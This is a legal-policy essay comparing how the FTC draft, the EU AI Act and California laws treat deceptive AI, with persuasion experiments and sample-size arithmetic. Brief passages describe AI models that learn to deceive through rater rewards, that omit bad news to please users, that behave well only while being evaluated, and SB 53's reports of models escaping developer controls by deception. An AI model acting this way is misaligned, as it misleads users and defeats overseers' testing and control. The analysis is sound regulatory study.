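In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how its ban on deception affects state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". In response, the FTC released a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July. The consultation closed on 31 July (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final version would not be binding. The law firm BCLP describes a policy statement as normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, though it still indicates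 what the FTC may do next.

Earlier FTC cases about AI mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do (Inside Privacy, 2026). One was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The new draft also starts with advertising, but the claims are vaguer. The FTC quotes marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". It concludes that AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the "best output possible" within the limits of their technology and resources.

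The FTC infers from this that customers who believe a system is meant to give the best answer will not expect the company to have trained it to pursue another goal to their detriment. The FTC accepts that AI systems have several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. It objects to companies that steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) and away from those that users set or would reasonably expect. One of its examples is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer sees as historical injustices.

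On this theory, the deception is hiding the steering, and the FTC presumes that it is material. In a footnote, the agency distinguishes steering by design from hallucinations, which result from the limits of the technology.

A company can fix the problem by making clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of the ones customers requested or would otherwise expect, according to a summary of the FTC's draft that Compliance Alliance (2026) reposted. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough. Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office who criticises much of the draft, considers this part faithful to the 1983 Deception Statement.

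### The company's aim as the disputed fact

The FTC seems to take two positions on intent. It says a company's motive is irrelevant, so a developer that slants answers to benefit society is as liable as one that does it for money. But it treats a false answer differently depending on whether the company designed the system to give it.

These positions are consistent because, on the FTC's reading, companies have promised only to aim for the best answer that the technology allows. If they had promised correct answers, every hallucination would break the promise, however hard they had tried. An honest mistake doesn't break the promise the FTC describes, but deliberate distortion does, because the company has misrepresented its aim. The FTC therefore has to prove what the company was trying to make the system do, but not why, or that the company wanted to fool anyone.

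Suppose a manager at the fund company tells its chatbot not to mention this year's results because he sincerely believes that customers who hear about the 20% fall will panic and sell at the worst moment. His good motive does not excuse the omission. If the chatbot instead misreads a table and reports a 20% gain, the error is a hallucination and the FTC's theory does not apply.

The case is harder when a developer rewards the chatbot for answers customers rate highly. Customers like good news, so the chatbot learns to leave out the fall, even though the developer did not choose that omission. If pleasing customers counts as an undisclosed objective, many chatbot companies are at risk, because developers commonly train models on people's ratings. Otherwise, the theory does not cover one of the most likely ways for a chatbot to become systematically misleading.

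The FTC would at least be looking for human decisions, which leave records, and would not have to establish what a chatbot intended. Steptoe, another law firm, suggests that companies consider whether they properly document decisions about steering and identify objectives that compete with accuracy. The FTC would presumably ask for such documents early.

### Why users might need to be told

The best argument for the FTC's approach is that customers cannot easily discover a chatbot's hidden objective by reading its answers. Each answer may be defensible by itself, and a customer who compares two chatbots may see that they disagree without learning which one is slanted.

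The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that wants the FTC to revise the draft substantially, has more faith in competition. It points out that Google quickly changed its chatbot after the public criticised ideologically charged false outputs. But people could see what was wrong with those outputs, whereas a subtle slant would attract less criticism and might last for years.

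The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, broadly supports the proposal. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) cites Pew Research Center findings that about half of American adults now use chatbots. When an AI summary appears in search results, people click on one of its cited sources only 1% of the time. FDD compares hidden influence on a chatbot to a hidden connection behind a product endorsement, which the FTC already requires people to disclose. The comparison is a good one because an endorsement may be sincere, yet the audience would still have given it less weight had they known about the payment.

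FDD is worried about foreign propaganda. It argues that governments such as Russia's and China's publish large amounts of free material that AI systems absorb in training or find on the web, and it wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on such sources. This proposal fits the FTC's draft badly, because in most cases the AI company did not want the propaganda in its system. FDD complains that the FTC has concentrated on intentional manipulation. A duty to disclose influences the company never chose would be closer to what AGCM required of DeepSeek.

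### What the 90% figure measures

The FTC's main evidence about consumers is that they accept AI outputs without checking the facts more than 90% of the time. For this figure, the FTC cites a Forbes article about Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The figure probably comes from Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026), which used a model to classify 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. For each conversation, the model recorded whether the user showed any of 11 habits, including checking facts.

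If that is the source, the figure is a share of conversations, not of answers. If 100 conversations had ten answers each, and in nine of them the user visibly checked one answer, 91% of conversations would have no visible check, but 99.1% of answers (991 of 1,000) would have none.

The figure could also overstate how trusting people are. Anthropic could not see whether users looked something up in another window, asked a colleague or compared the answer with what they already knew. Some conversations, such as those about a wedding speech, contain little to check. Anthropic studied only conversations with several exchanges, and warns that its sample probably leans towards early adopters.

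The figure is still relevant because if few people check, few will notice when a company has slanted the answers, and the slant could affect many decisions. But it does not show what people expect of a chatbot. Newspaper readers seldom check the facts either, and many know that their paper has a political line. Sayyed points out that people who rely on a chatbot may assume that it balances accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

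The figure also gives reason to doubt that warnings are an effective remedy. ICLE notes that Anthropic's terms already tell users not to rely on an answer without independently confirming it. If users check as rarely as the FTC believes, that instruction has had little effect. The Italian notices may also have little effect, although a line below the text box is easier to notice than a clause in the terms.

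### A promise made by a whole industry

Sayyed's main objection is that the FTC has assumed the implied claim its theory depends on. *Kraft* allows commissioners to rely on their own reading when a claim is reasonably clear from the face of an advertisement. But in the draft they combine slogans from different companies into one promise by the whole industry, though a customer of one company may never have seen another's slogan. Many of the slogans are also puffery, meaning boasts too vague for anyone to take as fact. It is hard to see how a court could show that a chatbot was not a "thinking partner". Where the claim is not obvious, Sayyed would require evidence, such as surveys, for each company.

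ICLE adds that the companies have expressly denied promising accuracy. OpenAI has said accuracy will never reach 100%, and in its terms for Grok, xAI warns users not to rely on the chatbot's outputs as truth.

The FTC has a good answer to ICLE, because a warning about errors does not disclose a hidden aim. A greengrocer whose sign says his scales are sometimes inaccurate has not told customers that he set them to read high. Similarly, the notice AGCM approved for DeepSeek would not protect a company that had secretly steered its chatbot.

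Sayyed's objection is harder to answer. In extreme cases, the FTC can reasonably presume what people expect without a survey. Someone who asks how many people died in a war does not expect the developer to have altered the number for political reasons. But it is less obvious what users expect when they ask about crime rates and the chatbot adds two paragraphs of unrequested context. To test whether a company's slogans create an expectation, a researcher could show one group its sign-up page and another group the same page without the slogans, then ask both what they think the company has trained the chatbot to do. If the answers were the same, the slogans would not be the source of the expectation, and the FTC would have to argue that the company wrongly left something out. Sayyed accepts that the agency may sometimes presume consumers' beliefs in omission cases.

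### No unsteered model

Other critics doubt that the FTC could identify a distortion even with good evidence about consumers. In joint comments, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) explain that a newly trained language model reproduces patterns in text and is unsuitable for many useful tasks. Developers teach it to answer questions through further training, often by asking people which of several answers they prefer. All of this steers the model, so the FTC has no neutral, accurate original against which to measure steering.

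The law firm ZwillGen makes much the same criticism in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026). ACT, a trade association for app developers, adds that the "best output" from a creative-writing tool differs from the best output from an assistant for children.

These critics are right that "best output" cannot serve as a general standard. But a chatbot told to hide the fund's 20% fall is clearly not aiming for the best description of the fund, even if nobody knows what that description would be. Sayyed suggests limiting the theory to matters that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to. The FTC could then still act on the fund chatbot, but not on its advice about a marriage or its view of a contested historical question.

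### Whose objectives the FTC chose

According to Sayyed, the FTC's examples all run in one political direction, concerning equity, historical injustices and left-wing ideology. A footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. The FTC does not explain why these are not deceptive, although an undisclosed safety rule also puts an objective the user did not choose ahead of her request. Sayyed also notes that the main evidence for the claim that companies secretly distort facts is a single Fox News report about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

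The FTC could have given a neutral reason for treating refusals differently. Users can usually see a refusal and look elsewhere, whereas a slanted figure looks like any other. This reasoning would apply equally to a chatbot that secretly favours its owner's products or its owner's conservative politics. But in the press release announcing the draft, the FTC (2026) emphasised ideology, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

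That emphasis strengthens the free speech objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves when they choose which posts to display, and that a government may not rebalance private speech because it considers the mix unfair. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories argue that developers' choices in training a model deserve the same protection. They ask readers to imagine a federal agency ordering newspapers with undisclosed ideological aims to change their editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. They add that a later administration could use the same power against chatbots whose answers on climate or vaccines it disliked. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the FTC made a very similar argument in February 2026 when it warned Apple News about its selection of stories.

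The FTC can reply that *Moody* did not decide whether training an AI model is protected expression, and that the Constitution protects commercial advertising less than other speech. Suppose a newspaper sold subscriptions by promising that its owner never interfered with the news pages, when in fact he rewrote them every night. The newspaper could hardly complain of censorship if a regulator objected to the promise. This reply works when a company has promised something that specific, but it is much weaker when the FTC has inferred the promise from a slogan, because nearly every publisher claims to care about the truth.

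Requiring disclosure raises a similar but smaller problem. The government can require a seller to state plain, uncontroversial facts about a product. Sayyed thinks it could therefore require a developer to describe factually what a system is meant to do, but could not make the developer call its own design "ideology".

### Colorado's law

The FTC also maintains that a state requirement does not excuse a company's deception, and that federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with the ban on deception. It gives the example of Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, fearing that a company might sacrifice accuracy to avoid liability under the Act and then hide that it had done so.

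The FTC would have a strong case if a state ordered companies to slant their answers and forbade them to tell customers, because no company could obey both governments. But ICLE knows of no state AI law that prevents companies from complying with federal law. Sayyed argues that the FTC's own remedy defeats its argument, because a company can follow Colorado's rules and tell its customers so.

ICLE suspects that the FTC may have meant only that obeying a state law is no defence to a charge of deception. That claim is much easier to support. Sayyed cites a 1976 case about the retailer Spiegel, in which a federal appeals court held that the FTC could find a violation even if Illinois law allowed what the company had done.

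## Statutes written for AI: intent, effect or a reasonable person

The AGCM and the FTC have had to apply general consumer law to chatbots, while legislators in the EU and California have passed laws specifically about AI. For each law, the legislators had to decide whether a rule on deception should depend on someone's intent, on a system's effect on people, or on what a reasonable person would think.

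### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act bans a short list of AI practices. The ban on manipulation and deception, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025 and has four conditions. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". These must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

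The main guide to these words is the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the European Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission reads the list of techniques as three separate items: subliminal, purposefully manipulative, and deceptive. On this reading, "purposefully" does not apply to deception. A company could argue that the adverb covers both adjectives, as it would in "deliberately false or misleading", so the ban does not cover accidental deception. The words "or the effect" weaken this argument but do not defeat it, because a company can mislead people on purpose without meaning to change what they do.

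The European Commission says a deceptive technique involves presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing them in a way that undermines their free choice. Authorities should normally consider the average member of the group a system affects, as in consumer law. But if a system tailors its manipulation to one person, they may consider how it could affect that person. This is useful for chatbots, because the person misled may be the only one who sees the answer.

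As the Commission understands the "effect" in Article 5(1)(a), authorities have to show only that a technique is likely to change people's behaviour or capable of doing so, not that anyone's behaviour has already changed. On that reading, the ban is closer to one of Klass's causal-predictive rules than to an actual-effect test.

The Commission borrowed this reading from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, but the AI Act's wording supports it less well. The Directive covers practices that cause, or are likely to cause, a consumer to take a different decision. In Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, "reasonably likely" describes only the harm, while the technique must work by "causing" people to take a decision. A company under investigation could argue that the authority has to find real people who decided differently. The authority could reply that the Act is a safety law, and that having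 to wait for victims would defeat its purpose of preventing harm.

### Deception that nobody intended

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 covered only subliminal techniques that a system deployed "in order to" distort behaviour. The final text instead requires that the techniques have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. In Recital 29 of the Act's preamble, the legislators explained that such techniques subvert people's autonomy, decision-making and free choices. This reason for the ban applies whether or not anyone intended the result.

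Even the word "objective" need not refer to a human aim. The European Commission thinks that the provider (the Act's term for the developer), the deployer or the system itself may pursue the objective. It relies on the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers systems with implicit as well as explicit objectives. The objective is also separate from the system's official purpose, since a company would not state in the instructions for use that its chatbot is meant to mislead customers.

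The Commission describes how a system could learn to deceive without anyone intending it. The training data may contain many examples of manipulation, people who rate a model's answers may reward manipulative ones without noticing, or deception may improve the system's performance at its task. The Commission cites Ward and colleagues' *Honesty Is the Best Policy* on this last point, but its reading of the ban is wider than the paper's definition of deception. The fund chatbot that earned points for brevity did not deceive under that definition, but it could still fall under the effect branch of Article 5(1)(a).

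The Commission's clearest example is a well-being chatbot that a company designed to encourage healthy habits. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise hard without resting or drinking water, and one could reasonably expect some of them to suffer a heart attack. The ban applies even though the company did not intend the harm, unless it has taken appropriate measures to prevent it.

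The Commission thinks that, if significant harm is reasonably likely, the ban may also cover a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the test is over, and then resumes its bad behaviour. Such a system deceives its testers and presumably distorts the decision to release it or keep it running. This reading would extend a rule that resembles consumer protection to developers' supervision of their own AI systems.

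### Why the ban does not cover every error

Read literally, a ban on false information that affects people's decisions could cover any serious mistake by a chatbot. The European Commission avoids this mainly by considering how careful the company was. A system that only hallucinates may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has told users about its limitations and added safeguards, and the system was neither intended nor deployed for sensitive settings such as health, education or elections. For harm generally, the Commission considers whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen it and whether they took suitable steps to prevent it.

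These limits make the effect branch much like negligence. An authority does not have to prove what anyone at the company wanted, but a company that tested its system properly and fixed the problems it found has a strong defence. This is sensible because otherwise the developer of any widely used chatbot would regularly break the law. But little of this is in the text of Article 5(1)(a), so a company that relies on its precautions is relying partly on guidelines that courts may not follow.

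The requirement of significant harm excludes many more cases. Relevant factors include how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether they are vulnerable. If the fund chatbot's omission persuades a pensioner to invest most of her savings and she loses a third of them, the harm is probably significant. A customer who loses £50 has a complaint under consumer law but not under Article 5.

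The Commission considers how many people are affected, but it also wants the effect on each individual to be material and significant. If a chatbot misled a million people into losing £5 each, the ban would probably not apply, even though the total loss of £5 million would be serious. This is a large gap for a system that talks to millions of people, though the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fills part of it.

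The Commission cites the size of the fines as a reason to interpret all the bans narrowly. A company that breaches Article 5 may have to pay €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 rolled back none of the rules already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The regulation also added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

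### One chatbot under three disclosure laws

A narrower kind of deception is letting people think they are talking to a human. Suppose an app offers lonely people conversation with a chatbot called Laura. Before each reply, Laura pauses while three dots move on the screen, as if someone were typing. It never says whether it is human or AI, and it sometimes recommends a paid subscription.

California's bot law, passed in 2018 and effective 1 July 2019, depends on intent. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". The purpose must also be to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to sell something or influence a vote. A person who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under the law.

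If Laura's designers added the pauses because testers found instant replies unsettling, the company has not broken this law, no matter how many users the pauses fool. A memo with the line "people upgrade more often when they think Laura is real" would prove that the company intended to mislead users about what Laura is. But if Laura describes the subscription's price and features accurately, the company can argue that it deceived nobody about the content, though a prosecutor might answer that the content also includes Laura's statements such as "I'd miss you if you left".

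The double requirement was partly a response to worries about free speech. The digital rights group EFF had opposed an earlier, broader version of the bill because people also use bots for art, satire and political comment. The final wording does not cover most of those bots.

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies a reasonable person test instead. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, so it would not cover the fund company's chatbot. If a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing that it is human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not.

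The setting matters, but the designers' reasons for the pauses no longer do. A reasonable person who has downloaded an app advertised as "your AI friend" knows that Laura is AI, but one who clicked on a link reading "Laura is online now" may not. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that Laura is AI and remind the user at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

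Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, starts from the opposite presumption. Providers must design AI systems that interact with people so that those people learn that they are dealing with AI. The article uses a reasonable-person test, equivalent to the European Court's average consumer, only in an exception for cases where this is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances.

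Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the provider has to demonstrate that the exception applies. The Commission would limit it to cases where an average person in the likely audience has almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI system. It adds that people who know chatbots exist do not necessarily recognise one when they encounter it. Mistral assumed the opposite when it argued that everybody knows AI systems hallucinate.

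Suppose a survey found that 30% of Laura's users thought they were talking to a person. Under SB 243, the operator could argue that a reasonable person would conclude what the other 70% did. Under Article 50, the 30% would rule out the exception, because it shows much more than a trace of doubt. Under the bot law, the survey would matter only as evidence of what the company knew and perhaps wanted.

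Mentioning AI in the terms and conditions would not be enough for Laura's provider to comply with Article 50. The European Commission also considers a general line such as "Services on this website use AI" inadequate. One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but a companion app probably needs reminders because users may become attached to it. Laura must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks or seems confused about it, and a playful "what do you think?" would not meet that requirement.

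The Commission goes further than the average-person test requires. It thinks a provider cannot rely on the exception at all if children, elderly people or people with disabilities may use the system and find it less obvious that they are dealing with AI. Nearly every consumer chatbot has such users, so the exception would apply mainly to professional tools, household appliances and some video games. A provider could object that the Commission has replaced the average user with the most vulnerable one. The wording gives that objection good support, but a provider would have little reason to litigate it, because a one-line notice would avoid the dispute.

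### Honest and reasonable statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, concerns what developers say about their most powerful models, whereas the laws discussed so far concern what an AI system does to its users.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from these models or about how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and must not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. The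 law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances".

This exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot give expert help with making a biological weapon, and outside researchers later show that it can. If the safety team believed the claim after thorough testing, the exception applies. If the team believed it after asking the model only six questions, the exception does not apply, although honest belief was enough to clear the directors in *Derry v Peek*. If the published tests looked convincing but the team knew of a way round the model's refusals, the statement might seem reasonable to an outsider, but the developer did not make it in good faith.

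This is close to the rule Parliament adopted for prospectuses in 1890, which required directors to have reasonable grounds for an honest belief. It also makes it easier to decide what a company knows. If the press office calls a model safe without knowing about an engineer's bad test result, the state could argue that it was unreasonable to publish the claim without asking the engineers.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the exception among the changes that narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Removing the audits may matter more than the exception, because the reasonableness of a statement becomes an issue only after somebody finds out that it is false.

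*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, criticises the law for having no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. The criticism is fair, although the law protects employees responsible for safety who report violations to the state's attorney general. Such an employee may know about the engineer's test result when no outsider does.

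The records that developers have to keep may also help. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) discusses an investors' lawsuit over Cruise, a maker of driverless cars. After one of them hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. The court compared this with the company's reports to regulators and found the gaps large enough for the investors to allege both falsity and scienter. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Lawyers could compare those summaries with an optimistic press release in the same way. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require similar summaries and prohibit false or misleading ones.

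A ban on misleading statements can also make companies say less. Readers debated this in the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post. One commenter thought the penalty was beneficial on balance as long as developers had to say something sufficiently detailed about catastrophic risk. SB 53 does require large developers to publish a framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, so they can't stay completely silent, though they can still use vague wording.

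SB 53 also treats models themselves as capable of deception. A developer must file a report within 15 days of discovering that a model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to escape its controls, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The legislature did not define deception or require proof of what the model intended. It could leave this open because the consequence is a report, not a finding of fault. Elsewhere in the law, the legislature avoided the question by describing what a model does on its own as conduct that would be a crime, such as theft by false pretences, "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

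### Vague rules and rules that are easy to escape

| Law | Test | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Intent to mislead about the bot's identity, in order to deceive about content | Anyone who uses a bot to sell or to influence votes | 1 July 2019 |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Objective or effect of distorting behaviour, with significant harm | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
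| SB 243 | Whether a reasonable person would think the chatbot is human | Operators of companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 | False or misleading statement, unless honest and reasonable | Developers of the most powerful models | 1 January 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Disclosure, unless AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person | Providers | 2 August 2026 |

Critics of effect and reasonable-person rules object that companies cannot tell in advance what these rules prohibit. Article 5(1)(a) gives this objection some support, because the Act does not define the article's terms "materially", "appreciably" and "significant", and the Commission's explanation repeatedly ends in a case-by-case assessment. A developer also has to predict how strangers will react to answers the system has not yet produced. An intent rule is easier to follow because developers know their own intentions.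 Laura's designers, for example, know why they added the pauses.

The usual reply is that intent rules are too easy to escape. The designers can say the pauses are for comfort, and a careful company will not write the memo about upgrades. The problem is bigger when a model learns to imitate human hesitation during training, because there may be no designer whose intent a court could examine. A company could then profit from a deception it did not order or look for.

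Vagueness in a law matters less when it is easy to be sure of complying. Laura's operator may be unsure what a reasonable person would think, but it can remove the doubt by adding a notice. A developer worried about Article 5(1)(a) has no such simple fix, because a notice that Laura is AI does not prevent it from giving dangerous advice. The European Commission thinks the ban may still cover a deceptive system that carries a label. This uncertainty, together with fines of up to 7% of turnover, is a good reason for the Commission's narrow reading of the ban.

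Legislators can also avoid both problems by requiring the same disclosure from everyone. As Pao and colleagues explain, a 2025 Utah law requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to disclose at several points that the chatbot is AI. Nobody has to prove intent or imagine a reasonable user. This works because there is only one fact to disclose, and the legislators knew it beforehand. They could not have written a similar rule for the fund chatbot, because it might leave out this year's losses in one conversation and the management fees in another.

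## Measuring effects on millions of users: the covert persuasion experiment

The fund chatbot's omissions may differ between conversations, but researchers can still measure their average effect on customers. A recent experiment on political persuasion measured a similar average effect, and its results show that the choice of which effect to measure matters a great deal.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

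*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's initial view without disclosing that it was doing so. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

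Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The 1-point figure is an average over the whole group, which presumably includes people who hardly ever discussed the policy. If the subject came up for only one user in ten, a 1-point average would mean a 10-point shift among those users. An open persuader can raise the subject at once, but only with people who agree to talk. Velez and colleagues therefore think earlier experiments, which assigned people to openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracy. Similarly, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a study of nearly 20,000 conversations in which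 AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but sees no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments.

The covert effect is also hard to distinguish from zero. With three equal groups of about 1,053 people each, a simple comparison of two groups has a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would reduce the standard error to about 0.026 if earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, and the 95% interval would then run from roughly −0.02 to 0.09. On these assumptions, the experiment is good evidence that the average effect was small, but weak evidence that there was any effect.

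### Persuading and misleading

Under an intent test, the covert chatbot would be worse than the open conversation, because its designers deliberately hid what it was doing. The open conversation's designers also wanted to persuade people but did not disguise this. An actual-effect test based on changes in attitude reverses the order, because the open conversation moved people about 21 times as far on the yes-or-no question.

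Other experiments show that a designer's purpose is a poor guide to a chatbot's effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade but let the AI provide relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, with no detectable difference from the version told to persuade.

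However, a change of opinion doesn't show that anyone was misled. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them. If a chatbot changes a voter's mind by giving her accurate figures on the cost of a policy, it hasn't misled her. If it invents a study and she believes the study is real, it has misled her even if she keeps her opinion. An actual-effect test of misleadingness therefore has to include questions about facts.

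Users of the covert chatbot probably believed, falsely, that it was an ordinary chatbot, and a question about economic policy would not detect that belief. A researcher who asked "What is this chatbot set up to do?" might find that it had misled nearly everyone. Under an actual-effect test based on that question, the covert chatbot would be worse, as it is under the intent test. Under its 2026 draft, the FTC would presume that the hidden steering mattered to customers. The 1-point shift suggests that the steering had little effect on their views on this policy, though some might have chosen a different chatbot had they known about it.

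False claims can make a chatbot more persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, but they were much less able to promote conspiracies when instructed to provide only accurate information. Other researchers checked nearly half a million claims that chatbots made in political conversations. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, arguments packed with information persuaded people most, but the more information they contained, the less accurate they tended to be.

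Arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission, as a researcher quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) pointed out, so checking individual claims can miss them. The fund sentence, for example, would pass a fact-check.

### A million people and 39,200 per group

A 1-point shift among 100 million users is a million people. In the experiment, though, the chatbot argued against each user's view, so supporters and opponents of the policy shifted towards each other's positions. Much of the effect of these shifts would cancel out in an election. A company that pushed all its users the same way could have a larger political effect with the same small shift per person.

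Detecting such a shift takes a large study. Suppose a researcher compares two groups on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. She wants an 80% chance of detecting a real 1-point difference, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people she needs in each group is:

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.01² ≈ 39,200

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements, and 0.01 is the difference she is looking for. Because that difference is squared, detecting an effect ten times as large takes a hundredth as many people, or about 390 per group, while detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many, or about 157,000 per group.

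A company with 100 million users can find 78,400 participants almost immediately. A regulator that paid a survey panel £2 per person would spend about £157,000, and an individual customer could not run the study.

A court might also ignore the result, because 1% is far below the 10% or so that has counted as a significant minority in American advertising cases. But a court that considers only the percentage would treat an advertisement that misleads 15% of its 5,000 readers (750 people) as a more serious case than a chatbot that misleads 1% of its 100 million users (a million people).

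Another way to measure the problem is to count misleading answers. If one answer in 10,000 is misleading, a random sample of 30,000 answers has about a 5% chance of containing none:

(1 − 0.0001)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An auditor who checks 30,000 answers and finds nothing wrong can therefore state with 95% confidence that misleading answers are rarer than 1 in 10,000. If she finds one, she needs a sample of about 47,400 to support the same statement. At a minute per answer, even the smaller sample takes 500 hours to read. The calculation assumes she recognises every misleading answer. If she misses half of them, finding none shows only that the rate is below 1 in 5,000.

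Even at a rate this low, a chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day could pass the audit while giving up to 10,000 misleading answers a day.

### Testing a chatbot whose answers vary

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the fund company's chatbot misleads customers about this year's results. She could begin with a random sample of real conversations about the fund's performance. People who know the true figures would read each conversation and record whether the chatbot mentioned the 20% fall. Questions the investigator wrote herself would be a poor substitute, since customers may ask in ways she wouldn't think of.

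The sample would show how often the chatbot leaves out the fall, but not what customers conclude. To find that out, she could randomly assign new customers either to the current chatbot or to a version instructed to state this year's result whenever it discusses performance. Each customer can see different words, because she is comparing versions of the chatbot rather than sentences, and the variation between answers is part of the effect she wants to measure. This largely meets Klass's condition that conduct must recur before a study of its effects is useful.

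Results for one model may not hold for the next. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The investigator would therefore have to repeat at least some of her work after a major update.

She should ask both groups what they believe about the fund before and after they use the chatbot. The first answers let her adjust for differences that existed from the start. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is 0.8, the sample needed to detect a 1-point effect falls from 39,200 to about 14,100 per group. But asking "Has the fund fallen this year?" in advance may prompt customers to raise the subject with the chatbot. She could hide the question among several others, or ask only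 half the customers beforehand and see whether asking makes a difference.

The timing of the second set of questions matters too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how far people in the UK agreed with political statements before and after talking to a chatbot. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. For the fund, the most important moment is when the customer decides whether to invest, which may be minutes after the conversation.

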